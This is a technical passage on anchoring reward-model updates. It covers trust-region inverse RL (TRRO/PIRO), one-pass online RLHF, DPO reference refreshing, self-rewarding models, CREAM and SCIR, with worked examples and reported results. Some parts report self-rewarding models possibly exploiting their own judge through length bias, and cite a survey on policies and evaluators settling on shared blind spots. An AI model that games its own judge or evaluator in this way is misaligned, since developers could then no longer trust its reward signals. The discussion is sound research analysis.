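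*NOPA* (2023) combines the two approaches. A neural network proposes a handful of goals, and a planner rejects those that don't fit what the person has done. The planner can't add a goal that the network didn't propose. If developers retrained such a network only on recent tasks, it could stop proposing older goals, and a penalty on change would be useful again.

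## What can be proved about small, constrained reward updates?

The AssistanceZero ablation tested one penalty in one game, but two theoretical results from 2025 apply more widely. Chen and colleagues use a trust region in inverse reinforcement learning and prove that an update near the old reward never makes an expert's demonstrations less likely. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the later version of their *RLHF Pipeline* paper, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can learn from each comparison once, discard it and still approach the true reward. Both theorems rest on strong assumptions and very conservative constants, so both teams tested something looser than what they had proved.

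### The likelihood of an expert's choices

Chen and colleagues call their framework for learning from demonstrations Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO). For any candidate reward r_θ, they take π_θ to be the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Because of the entropy bonus, π_θ chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. The objective is the average log-probability that π_θ gives to the expert's actions:

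ℓ(θ) = E_expert[log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is a situation and a is what the expert did in it. A discount factor γ makes each later step count for less.

The same quantity can be written as a difference in earnings:

ℓ(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_θ, r_θ)

J(π, r) is the discounted total of reward and entropy for policy π under reward r. The expert policy is π_E, and its entropy is omitted because it is constant. Making the demonstrations more likely therefore means narrowing the gap between the expert's total and the best policy's total under the learned reward.

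Take a task with a single step. An expert chooses between A and B and picks A 80% of the time. Let B have a reward of 0 and A a reward of w. The policy π_θ then picks A with probability σ(w), just as in the Bradley–Terry model, and

ℓ(w) = 0.8w − log(1 + e^w)

At w = 0 this is −0.693. It peaks at −0.500, where w = log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the policy picks A 80% of the time, as the expert does.

### A surrogate built from the old policy

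In a longer task, calculating ℓ for a new reward means training a new policy first. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the old policy, π_old, while they search for the new reward. They replace ℓ with a surrogate:

ℓ_old(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_old, r_θ)

At the old reward, the surrogate has the same value and the same slope as ℓ. Elsewhere it is too high, because π_old is no longer the best policy for r_θ and so the subtracted term is too small. In the example, starting from w = 0, the surrogate is the straight line 0.3w − 0.693:

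| Reward for A | Surrogate | True log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1.2 | −0.333 | −0.503 |
| 3 | 0.207 | −0.649 |
| 5 | 0.807 | −1.007 |

A learner that maximized the surrogate would keep raising w. By w = 5, the demonstrations are less likely than at the start, but the surrogate is positive, which is impossible for a log-probability.

An ordinary gradient step can overshoot in the same way. An earlier method, ML-IRL, uses steps that shrink over time, and its designers proved that it converges. But Chen and colleagues point out that convergence doesn't guarantee that each step is an improvement.

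### The lower bound

Their main theorem limits how far the surrogate can be wrong. Let ε be the largest change in reward for any action in any situation. Then

ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − C · ε

C = 2|A| / (1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)|A|R + (2 + γ − γ²)|A| log|A|] / (1 − γ)⁴

|A| is the number of available actions and R is the largest reward in absolute value. The proof follows the effect of a reward change through the task. If no reward changes by more than ε, the long-run value of an action changes by at most ε / (1 − γ). This limits the change in the policy, which in turn limits the change in the situations that the policy reaches.

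TRRO chooses the θ_new that maximises the right-hand side. The log-likelihood then cannot fall:

1. By the theorem, ℓ(θ_new) is at least ℓ_old(θ_new) − Cε.
2. Since θ_new maximises this expression, its value there is at least its value at θ_old.
3. At θ_old, ε is zero and the surrogate is exact, so the value is ℓ(θ_old).

Algorithms of this type are called minorization–maximization. They repeatedly maximise a function that lies below the true objective and touches it at the current estimate.

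### Why the published bound permits no step

When there is more than one action, C is so large that it rules out any update, though Chen and colleagues remark only that it is often too large and makes the updates too small. If no reward changes by more than ε, the surrogate can rise by at most 2ε / (1 − γ), because each policy's discounted visits add up to 1 / (1 − γ). The penalty is Cε, and C is greater than 2 / (1 − γ), so the penalty exceeds any possible gain. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 2.7 billion, while the surrogate gains at most 200 per unit of reward change.

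The bound is therefore highest at the old reward. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues mention that the procedure can get stuck there, a known limitation of minorization–maximization. With the constant in their theorem, it always gets stuck, and the only reason the log-likelihood never falls is that the reward never changes.

The idea is sound, and penalizing the square of the change would repair it. Substituting the old policy for the expert in the earnings formula shows that the surrogate's error is exactly the discounted total of KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) over the situations the old policy visits. This total is at most ε² / (2(1 − γ)³). For small changes, a squared penalty is much smaller than a linear one, so the surrogate's gain can exceed it.

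In the one-step example, the error is at most (w − w_old)² / 8. Starting from w = 0, the learner maximises 0.3w − w²/8 and moves to w = 1.2. The bound guarantees a log-likelihood of at least −0.513 at w = 1.2, and the true value is −0.503. The next step moves w to about 1.33, and later steps bring it closer to 1.39 without passing it.

For long tasks, the guarantee still allows only tiny steps. At γ = 0.99, the squared penalty has a coefficient of 500,000, so the best guaranteed step changes each reward by at most 0.0002. A developer who wants to finish training has to take larger steps, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

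### The assumption of exact policy optimisation

The guarantee also requires π_old to be exactly the best policy for the old reward. Otherwise, the surrogate has the wrong value and slope even at the starting point.

Suppose the learner in the example has moved to w = 1.2, but its policy hasn't been retrained and still picks A half the time. The expert picks A 80% of the time, so the surrogate again has a slope of 0.3, and the learner takes another step of 1.2, to w = 2.4. This step lowers the log-likelihood from −0.503 to −0.567. With a fully trained policy, the slope would have been about 0.03.

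The same thing can happen in a neural network whenever reward updates outpace policy training. Limiting the reward change reduces the damage but doesn't replace policy training. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the stability of the whole system also depends on a stable policy optimiser.

### PIRO, the practical algorithm

Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) replaces C with an adjustable coefficient μ. It also replaces the largest reward change with a root sum of squares over sampled actions, because the maximum isn't differentiable. Each iteration has three steps:

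1. Train the policy for a few rounds on the current reward, using a standard algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic.
2. Sample some of the expert's actions and some of the policy's own. Adjust the reward by several gradient steps to increase the surrogate minus μ times the reward change.
3. Compare the size of the change with a target. If it was well above the target, raise μ for the next iteration, and if it was well below, lower μ.

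Unlike the coefficient on a squared penalty, this μ slows the reward's movement without setting a natural stopping point. In the one-step example, PIRO's objective is 0.3w − μ|w|, apart from a constant. If μ is below 0.3, the objective keeps rising as w grows, and if μ is above 0.3, it is best to leave the reward unchanged. Much of the limit on the reward's movement comes from the number of gradient steps and the adjustment of μ between iterations.

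Performance doesn't appear to be sensitive to these settings. It changed little when Chen and colleagues tried targets between 0.1 and 1, and values between 1 and 2 for the two factors used to adjust μ.

### Results on robots and animal behaviour

The PIRO experiments used five simulated walking and running tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and four harder robotics tasks. In three of the harder tasks, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze, and in the fourth, a robot hand had to manipulate a pen. The learner received one expert demonstration per task, except for the pen task, where it received ten. The experiments compared PIRO with up to 12 earlier methods on each task. The table gives average returns over five runs, measured with each task's true reward.

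| Task | Expert | ML-IRL | Best earlier method | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,795 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,536 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Maze, small | 35.6 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 25.7 |
| Maze, medium | 26.9 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| Maze, large | 11.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
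| Hand with pen | 1,063 | −251 | 44 | 254 |

PIRO had the highest return of any learner on eight of the nine tasks. ML-IRL is the most informative comparison because it also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations but doesn't penalise reward changes. PIRO's lead over ML-IRL was modest on the MuJoCo tasks and very large in the mazes. The penalty may not explain all of this lead, since PIRO can also take several policy and reward steps per iteration, whereas the basic procedure takes one of each.

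In a further case study, on modelling the behaviour of real animals, Chen and colleagues report that PIRO outperformed its rivals.

They also checked the learned reward itself. On a 7 × 7 grid where the true reward was the negative distance to a target, the learned reward closely matched the true one. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, they learned a reward in still air and then used it to train a policy with wind added. The craft usually landed.

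These results support PIRO as an algorithm more than they support the theorem. The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, but a simulated robot's joints can move by any amount. It also concerns the likelihood of the demonstrations, while the table shows returns. PIRO's returns also fluctuated during training in the mazes. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as ML-IRL's. GAIL, an older method that trains the reward and the policy against each other, took only 3 to 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO's faster convergence makes up for the extra time.

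### Learning from one comparison at a time

Li and colleagues study comparisons instead of demonstrations. In the usual approach, a developer adds each new comparison to the stored data and refits the reward model to all of it. If the developer refits after every comparison, the work per update grows with the dataset. Li and colleagues' one-pass method does a fixed amount of work per comparison.

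Let z be the difference between the features of answers A and B, and let y be 1 if the person picked A and 0 otherwise. The update is

θ_new = the θ that minimises g · θ + (1/2η) (θ − θ_old)ᵀ H (θ − θ_old)

g = (σ(z · θ_old) − y) z

The vector g is the gradient of the log loss on the newest comparison, and η is a step size. The matrix H holds the accumulated curvature, or precision. It starts as λ times the identity matrix. Each comparison then adds p(1 − p) z zᵀ, where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers A. The minimum has a simple formula:

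θ_new = θ_old − η H⁻¹ g

If the new weights exceed an assumed maximum length, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest allowed point.

The method uses the Gaussian penalty from the Bayesian section, but with the full matrix of second derivatives, H, instead of one precision per weight. It is a form of online mirror descent, the family that includes Kivinen and Warmuth's updates. It measures distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For the function ½ θᵀHθ, this gap is half the squared distance weighted by H.

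Kivinen and Warmuth replaced the logistic loss with its tangent, which is a crude approximation. Earlier work by Faury and colleagues kept the exact loss, but the exact update has no simple formula, so each comparison required a small optimisation. Li and colleagues use a second-order approximation by including the newest comparison's curvature in H. This keeps some of the exact loss's accuracy and still needs only one step.

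### Why the old comparisons can go

Like the Laplace approximation, the one-pass method replaces the total log loss on past comparisons with a quadratic. The developer only has to store the quadratic's lowest point, θ_old, and its curvature, H, which take up the same amount of memory no matter how many comparisons accumulate.

The earlier one-weight model has an old weight of 2, a curvature of 1 and η = 1. When a person makes a choice that contradicts the model, the Newton step from the Bayesian section lowers the weight to 1.20. A second choice of the same kind lowers it to 0.64. Refitting to both choices together, with the same starting penalty, gives 0.67. The small difference is the approximation error that builds up in any batch-by-batch update.

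With two weights, the curvatures also determine which one moves more. Suppose the weights on accuracy and agreeableness are (2, 0), and past comparisons have given them curvatures of 20 and 1. A person then prefers an answer that is less accurate by 1 and more agreeable by 1. The update gives weights of (1.96, 0.79). The weight on agreeableness rises, while the weight on accuracy barely changes because past comparisons gave much more evidence about it. If both curvatures were 1, the weights would be (1.27, 0.73), and the predicted probability of preferring an answer that is more accurate by 1 would drop from 0.88 to 0.78.

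Li and colleagues use the 4,096 outputs of a language model's last layer as features, so the matrix H has 16.8 million entries and takes up as much memory as the feature differences for 4,096 comparisons. If the features are fixed, discarding old comparisons therefore saves memory only when there are more than a few thousand of them. It starts to save computation at a smaller number, because refitting has to process all the old comparisons repeatedly.

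### How close the estimate stays to the true reward

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how people choose. There must be a fixed vector of true weights, θ*, such that the true reward of answer a to prompt x is

r(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ*

and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with this reward. The feature map φ must be known and must not change. In practice φ is a pretrained language model without its last layer, and θ* is the ideal last layer.

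Under this assumption, Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds after every comparison t at once:

√[(θ* − θ_t)ᵀ H_t (θ* − θ_t)] ≤ β_t, where β_t grows like √d · (log(t/δ))²

Here d is the number of features and H_t is the curvature accumulated before comparison t. The inequality places θ* inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. In a direction with curvature h, the error is at most β_t / √h, so a hundred times the curvature makes the limit ten times tighter, apart from the slow growth of β_t. The limit stays loose in directions where the comparisons contain no information. For example, if every answer so far has been equally polite, the theorem barely constrains the weight on politeness.

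The bound for the one-pass estimate is tighter than earlier bounds for refitting on all the data. The earlier bounds were proportional to κ, the largest possible value of 1 / [p(1 − p)], while the new one, in the same units, is proportional to √κ. If score differences can reach 5, κ is about 150 and √κ is about 12. This doesn't show that the one-pass estimate is more accurate than a refit, because the earlier proofs may just have been less precise.

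As in TRRO, the constants are extremely conservative. If d = 4,096, feature vectors have length at most 1, and θ* has length at most 5, the theorem requires λ to be about 3.1 million. If the weights start at zero, 6,400 comparisons could then move the estimate by at most 0.03, so every predicted preference would stay between 0.48 and 0.52. The result describes how the error shrinks over a very long run, and a developer can't use it to choose settings for a few thousand comparisons.

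Li and colleagues also analyse a learner that selects which pairs to compare. It picks the pair whose score difference is most uncertain, given H. After T comparisons, the resulting policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

### The test with 6,400 comparisons

Li and colleagues simplified H for the experiments because inverting a matrix of this size after each comparison would be slow. They solved for the step approximately, using the curvature of the newest data plus a term that grows during training and is equal in all directions. This term makes later updates smaller, but it doesn't record which directions the old comparisons constrained. In the two-weight example, it would act like the equal curvatures that let the weight on accuracy fall to 1.27. The tested method is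 therefore a weaker anchor than the one in the theorem.

They also simplified how the learner chooses questions. It generates several answers to a prompt and asks for a comparison of the ones it scores highest and lowest, instead of calculating uncertainty from H.

The main test used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with pairs of answers. Each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, picked at random or by the learner. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons and training time for two language models, as reported in the June 2025 version of the paper.

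| Method | Questions | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Time | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Random | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 s |
| Refitting | Chosen | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass | Random | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass | Chosen | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass update cut training time by about 70% on both models, but didn't by itself make the reward model more accurate. With random questions, it scored about half a point below refitting on each model, a difference about as large as the reported spread.

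The best accuracy, 70.43% on Llama, came from combining the one-pass update with chosen questions. Choosing the questions added 1.46 points to the one-pass method and 0.31 points to refitting. On Qwen it added 0.31 points to the one-pass method and nothing to refitting, so the accuracy gain may be specific to one model and is less dependable than the time saving.

Li and colleagues report that, with 30,000 randomly sampled comparisons, the one-pass method learned faster and reached higher accuracy than refitting by stochastic gradient descent. Its small deficit with random comparisons may therefore disappear over a longer run.

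None of these experiments measures forgetting. The comparisons in each run came from a single dataset in random order, so later data didn't differ systematically from earlier data. Even in a test meant to imitate deployment, the 20 successive chunks all came from one dataset. A reward model with no anchor might have kept its earlier accuracy under these conditions.

The theorem also assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, and when the features change, the curvature stored in H no longer matches them. Li and colleagues leave this case to future work. Another assumption is that some linear reward fits people's choices. That assumption fails in the earlier example, where people liked answers of about 300 words best and the model could only multiply length by a weight, so there is no θ* for the estimate to approach.

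### Guarantees for a fixed target

TRRO's theorem guarantees that no update lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. It doesn't limit how far the learned reward can be from the expert's true reward, and several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. Li and colleagues' theorem does limit the estimate's distance from the true weights, θ*, but individual updates can still increase that distance. For example, a single careless answer from a rater can move the estimate away from θ*, and later comparisons then have to bring it back.

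They also differ in why they use an anchor. TRRO uses the same set of demonstrations for every update, so there is no earlier batch to forget. It limits changes to the reward because the old policy is a good substitute for the new one only when the new reward is close to the old one.

If a developer replaced the demonstrations with a new batch, the guarantee would apply only to the new batch. In the one-step example, suppose a second expert picks A only 20% of the time. Small steps that satisfy the theorem's conditions would take w from 1.39 to −1.39. Each step would make the second expert's choices more likely, but the average log-probability of the first expert's choices would fall from −0.50 to −1.33 overall.

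The one-pass method discards past comparisons and keeps only H and θ_old, so the anchor serves as its memory of them. But the theorem assumes a single θ*, so it doesn't cover preferences that drift.

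## What changes when one model both answers and judges?

The reward models in the earlier sections were separate from the policy, so a developer could anchor each one on its own. Some methods use a single model both to answer and to judge. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy's probabilities serve as the reward. In self-rewarding training, the model also labels the answers it will learn from next. Each update changes both the answers and the judge, and the judge's errors can feed back into its own training.

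### A reward defined by its reference

Recall that the best policy under a KL-penalised reward is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Rearranging the equation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

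Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. This leaves the implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio between the policy and its reference. DPO trains the policy by putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose β is 0.1. Training raises the log-probability of answer A from −50 to −40 and lowers that of answer B from −45 to −50. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for A and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 for B. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts a 0.82 probability that people prefer A.

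In an ordinary anchored update, the anchor is a separate penalty, and the reward model's scores can be interpreted without it. When one model both answers and judges, the anchor is part of the reward. The policy equals its reference at the start of training, so every implicit reward is zero and every predicted preference probability is 0.5. Changing the reference can reverse a preference without any change to the policy. If the reference had given A and B log-probabilities of −30 and −45, the same policy would have implicit rewards of −1.0 for A and −0.5 for B, and would prefer B.

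### Refreshing the reference during training

Standard DPO keeps the reference fixed. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried two ways of updating it:

- Hard update: every τ training steps, copy the policy's weights into the reference.
- Soft update: after every step, set the reference's weights to α · (policy weights) + (1 − α) · (old reference weights).

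With α = 0.6, one of the main settings, the original reference contributes only about 1% of the weights after five steps, so the reference follows the policy very closely.

A hard update resets all implicit rewards to zero. In the example, the predicted preference for A drops from 0.82 to 0.5. The policy itself is unchanged and still gives A a log-probability of −40, but the implicit reward now measures only what changes after the update. A developer who keeps a copy of the original reference can still recover the full reward by measuring the policy against that copy.

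The refresh also changes how the model learns from the next label. Before the refresh, the slope is 0.18 for a label that favours A and 0.82 for a label that favours B. Afterwards both slopes are 0.5, so the model learns more than before from labels that confirm its preference and less from labels that contradict it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues focused mainly on the curvature of the loss, which depends on p(1 − p). In this example, that product rises from 0.15 to 0.25. DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers and moves probability to answers outside the dataset. The researchers suspect that a nearly flat loss makes this hard to reverse, and that a refresh helps by restoring the curvature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is that the pull of a fixed reference grows as the policy improves and eventually blocks further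 progress.

The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow general instructions. Both models are versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. IPO and KTO are methods related to DPO that also use a reference model.

| Model and method | Fixed reference | Soft update (α = 0.8) | Hard update (τ = 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
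| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

Refreshing the reference model helped in every row, although the figures for the fixed reference come from another team's runs with the same set-up. Results on the older Pythia models were more mixed. At 6.9 billion parameters, DPO with soft updates lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summaries, while DPO with hard updates won more often on both.

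Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared answers from versions of a smaller Pythia model at equal KL divergence from its starting policy. At high divergence, the versions with refreshed references wrote better answers, so moving far from the original model was not harmful in itself. But GPT-4 judged the answers. Each model also trained on one fixed dataset, so the experiments don't show whether the implicit reward would keep preferences from an earlier batch.

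### When a model labels its own training data

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the human labels from the loop. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model, M1, then went through this cycle:

1. Answer: the model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. Judge: the same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the grades.
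3. Pair: the answers with the highest and lowest grades become a training pair.
4. Train: DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

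The judge improved slightly while training on its own labels. The larger gain came earlier, when training on grading examples that Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The agreement test uses human-written answers, so it doesn't measure how well M3 judges its own, much longer answers.

A small bias in the judge could explain the growing length. If M1 slightly overrates long answers, they tend to become the preferred answer in each pair, and DPO trains M2 to write longer answers. M2 then grades its own longer answers, and no outside label corrects the bias. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rates and leave open whether the model was exploiting its own judge. They did prefer the later models' answers in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts.

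A simplified version of the loop from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows how errors can grow. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, and each round uses the current model as the reference. With a KL penalty coefficient of one, exact training squares the odds between any two answers. If the model starts by giving the worse of two answers a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5, that probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds. The model becomes nearly certain without any new evidence, and would do so just as quickly if it had initially favored the better answer.

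If the original model stayed as the reference, each round would multiply the odds by 1.5, giving probabilities of 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84. A fixed reference slows this growth in confidence but doesn't correct the mistake.

### CREAM: comparing the judge with its predecessor

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use the previous round's model as a check on the current one. They worked with Llama models of about 7 billion weights, which are poor at grading from a prompt, so they ranked answers by implicit reward instead. The reference for this ranking is always the original model, so refreshing doesn't erase the reward. Each round has four steps:

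1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current and previous models each rank the five answers.
3. The program calculates c, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts.
4. The current model's best and worst answers form a training pair, with the label softened according to c.

The softened loss is

L = −c log P − (1 − c) log(1 − P)

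where P is the probability that the model in training gives to the best answer beating the worst.

Suppose the current model ranks five answers to a prompt 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the previous model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. They disagree about two of the ten pairs, so the share they agree on is 0.8. Training uses answer 1 as the preferred answer and answer 5 as the rejected one. An ordinary label would keep pushing P towards 1. If c, the average share over all prompts, is also 0.8, the softened loss is lowest at P = 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. If P were already 0.9, training would lower it.

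The same result comes from keeping the ordinary label and adding the penalty λ[−log P − log(1 − P)], with λ = 1/3. This penalty is lowest at P = 0.5. Apart from a constant, it is 2λ times the KL divergence from an even split to the model's prediction. CREAM therefore pulls the model towards having no preference. The previous judge affects only the strength of the pull, whereas an anchor on predictions would pull towards what the previous judge predicted:

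| Previous judge's probability that answer 1 is better | Best P with an anchor, λ = 1 | Best P with CREAM, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The last column is constant because c is an average over all prompts. Wang and colleagues describe their method as learning less from pairs on which the two judges disagree, but their algorithm applies the same softening to every pair in a round, even when both judges share a clear preference.

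### Accuracy and agreement by round

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with ordinary self-rewarding training that used the same implicit reward. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions, which measures its answers rather than its judgements. The last column gives the agreement between each CREAM model and the one before it.

| Model | Self-rewarding accuracy | CREAM accuracy | CREAM agreement |
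|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.2% | 80.2% | – |
| M2 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 0.39 or 0.73 |
| M3 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 0.92 |
| M4 | 79.3% | 83.7% | 0.87 |
| M5 | 75.6% | 83.1% | 0.89 |
| M6 | 68.6% | 82.7% | 0.81 |

Accuracy fell by more than 12 points between M2 and M6 without the softening, whereas with it accuracy peaked at M4 and then fell by one point. Successive judges in ordinary self-rewarding training ranked 39% and 46% of pairs the same way, less than the 50% expected from random rankings.

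The paper gives two figures for the agreement between M2 and M1, 0.39 and 0.73. Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable, but a value below 0.5 would give the reversed label more weight than the original. The next model would then learn to prefer the answers its judge had ranked last. That doesn't fit the improvement in M3, so 0.73 seems more plausible.

Other ways of discouraging strong preferences also helped, though less. A penalty of fixed strength on the gap between the two answers' probability ratios brought M3 to 81.8%. Wang and colleagues call it a KL penalty, but it also pulls the model towards no preference. An ensemble of three judges gave 81.3%, as did setting c by hand. The two versions of CREAM differ only in one number per round, and the accuracies have no error ranges, so part of the two-point gap between them may be chance.

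### Can two versions agree and both be wrong?

The current model started from the previous judge's weights and trained on its labels, so the two are likely to share mistakes. If both overrate long answers, their judgments of those answers will agree, and CREAM will treat the agreement as a sign of reliability.

The reported figures suggest that this happens often. CREAM's judge picked the better of two answers at most 70% of the time, while M3 agreed with M2 on 92% of pairs. If both judges are right 70% of the time and agree on 92% of pairs, each is right on half of the 8% where they disagree, so both are right on 66% of all pairs and both are wrong on 26%. When they agree, they are right 72% of the time (66/92), barely better than one judge alone. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58% of pairs but would be right on 84% of those.

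Setting c = 0.92 trains the model toward 92% confidence in labels that may be right only about 70% of the time. The training pairs are probably somewhat easier than average because they compare the best answer with the worst, but the labels are still likely to be overconfident. Successive versions of the judge can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement measures only stability.

Comparisons with an outside judge support the objection, at least for the weaker model. On Llama 2, CREAM ended with an average accuracy of 50.5%, against 40.1% for ordinary self-rewarding. Training on labels from a separate reward model, which also had the correct answers to the training questions, reached 59.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried using the separate reward model, instead of the previous version, for CREAM's second opinion. After one round, this raised the average from 48.8% to 50.2% on Llama 2 but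 made almost no difference on Llama 3. CREAM prevented most of the damage from bad labels but couldn't supply the information a better judge had.

### Two judges inside one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, get a second judgment from the current model itself. A DPO-trained model can judge a pair of responses by answering a grading prompt or through its implicit reward. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, these two methods disagreed on 48–52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

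Their method, SCIR, trains the two judges to agree and uses a pair of answers for DPO only when they do. When one judge is confident, meaning that it gives either answer a probability above 0.7, the loss pulls the other judge towards it. For example, suppose the implicit reward gives the first answer a probability of 0.9. If the prompted judge gives that answer 0.4, only the prompted judge moves. If it gives 0.2, both judges move towards each other, because the prompted judge is confident in the second answer.

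The two judges could also agree by both outputting 0.5, so Zhou and colleagues add a term that rewards confident predictions. CREAM's penalty, by contrast, reduces confidence. SCIR also doesn't use the previous round's judgements, so it makes the current model consistent with itself but doesn't directly protect what it learned from earlier batches.

SCIR measures the implicit reward against the original base model but runs DPO against the latest model, and the two references can give opposite preferences for the same policy. When training on a label, Zhou and colleagues use whichever reference sets the harder target, so that the policy has to favour the preferred answer relative to both references.

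After three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7%, the implicit reward alone at 14.2%, and a separate reward model at 15.9%. Removing the agreement training from the last round lowered SCIR's result to 22.7%, and removing pair selection lowered it to 22.4%.

On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known correct answers, these two judges were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed than either was overall. With the stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, their accuracy on agreed pairs rose over the rounds of SCIR but fell in ordinary self-rewarding. The two judges work differently, so they probably share fewer errors than two successive versions of one judge.

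The two judges still share the same weights, however, and both tend to favour long answers. Agreement between them can't reveal a bias they share, so Zhou and colleagues subtract a length penalty to correct for this one. A confident error in one judge can also spread to the other. In the first example above, Q moves to 0.9 whether or not P is right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in systems where the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, and reports that these systems often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

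### Does a KL penalty stop a shared model from drifting?

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tested the effect of using one small set of trainable weights for both answering and judging. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 3.1 billion weights, and trained only an adapter with 29.9 million. Unit tests scored the model's programs, so its own judgements never served as labels.

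The baseline learned from the test scores alone. The combined version also trained on two exercises made from the same programs: choosing the better of two programs and repairing a failing one. Both versions had a KL penalty towards the original model, with a coefficient of 0.02 in the baseline and 0.03 in the combined version. Batjargal and Tomuro set no upper limit on the divergence because they wanted to see how far it would go. After five rounds they found:

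| | Original model | Test scores only | With judging and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average tokens per program in training | – | about 180 | 95 |
| Pass rate on training problems | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| First-attempt pass rate on HumanEval (new problems) | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The combined version drifted about 34 times as far, despite its stronger KL penalty. In a sixth round, its pass rate on training problems rose to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score stayed below the original model's.

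The KL penalty may have been in the wrong place. It was part of the loss for learning from test scores, but the two exercises were trained in a separate phase without it, and most of the drift probably came from that phase. A shorter trial put less weight on the exercises and raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.02. The divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.014, but because both settings changed at once, it isn't clear which one helped. A penalty in both phases might have worked better.

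The drop on HumanEval is about four of 164 problems in a single run, so it could be chance. The drift in KL and length is much clearer. But the combined version also made more updates than the baseline, and repair had 20 times the weight of judging, so the result is weak evidence about judging in particular. Batjargal and Tomuro measured how much the model's code had changed, but not whether it still picked the better program. They suggest giving the judge a separate adapter, which would also let a developer anchor the judge on its own.

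### Keeping the judge able to tell answers apart

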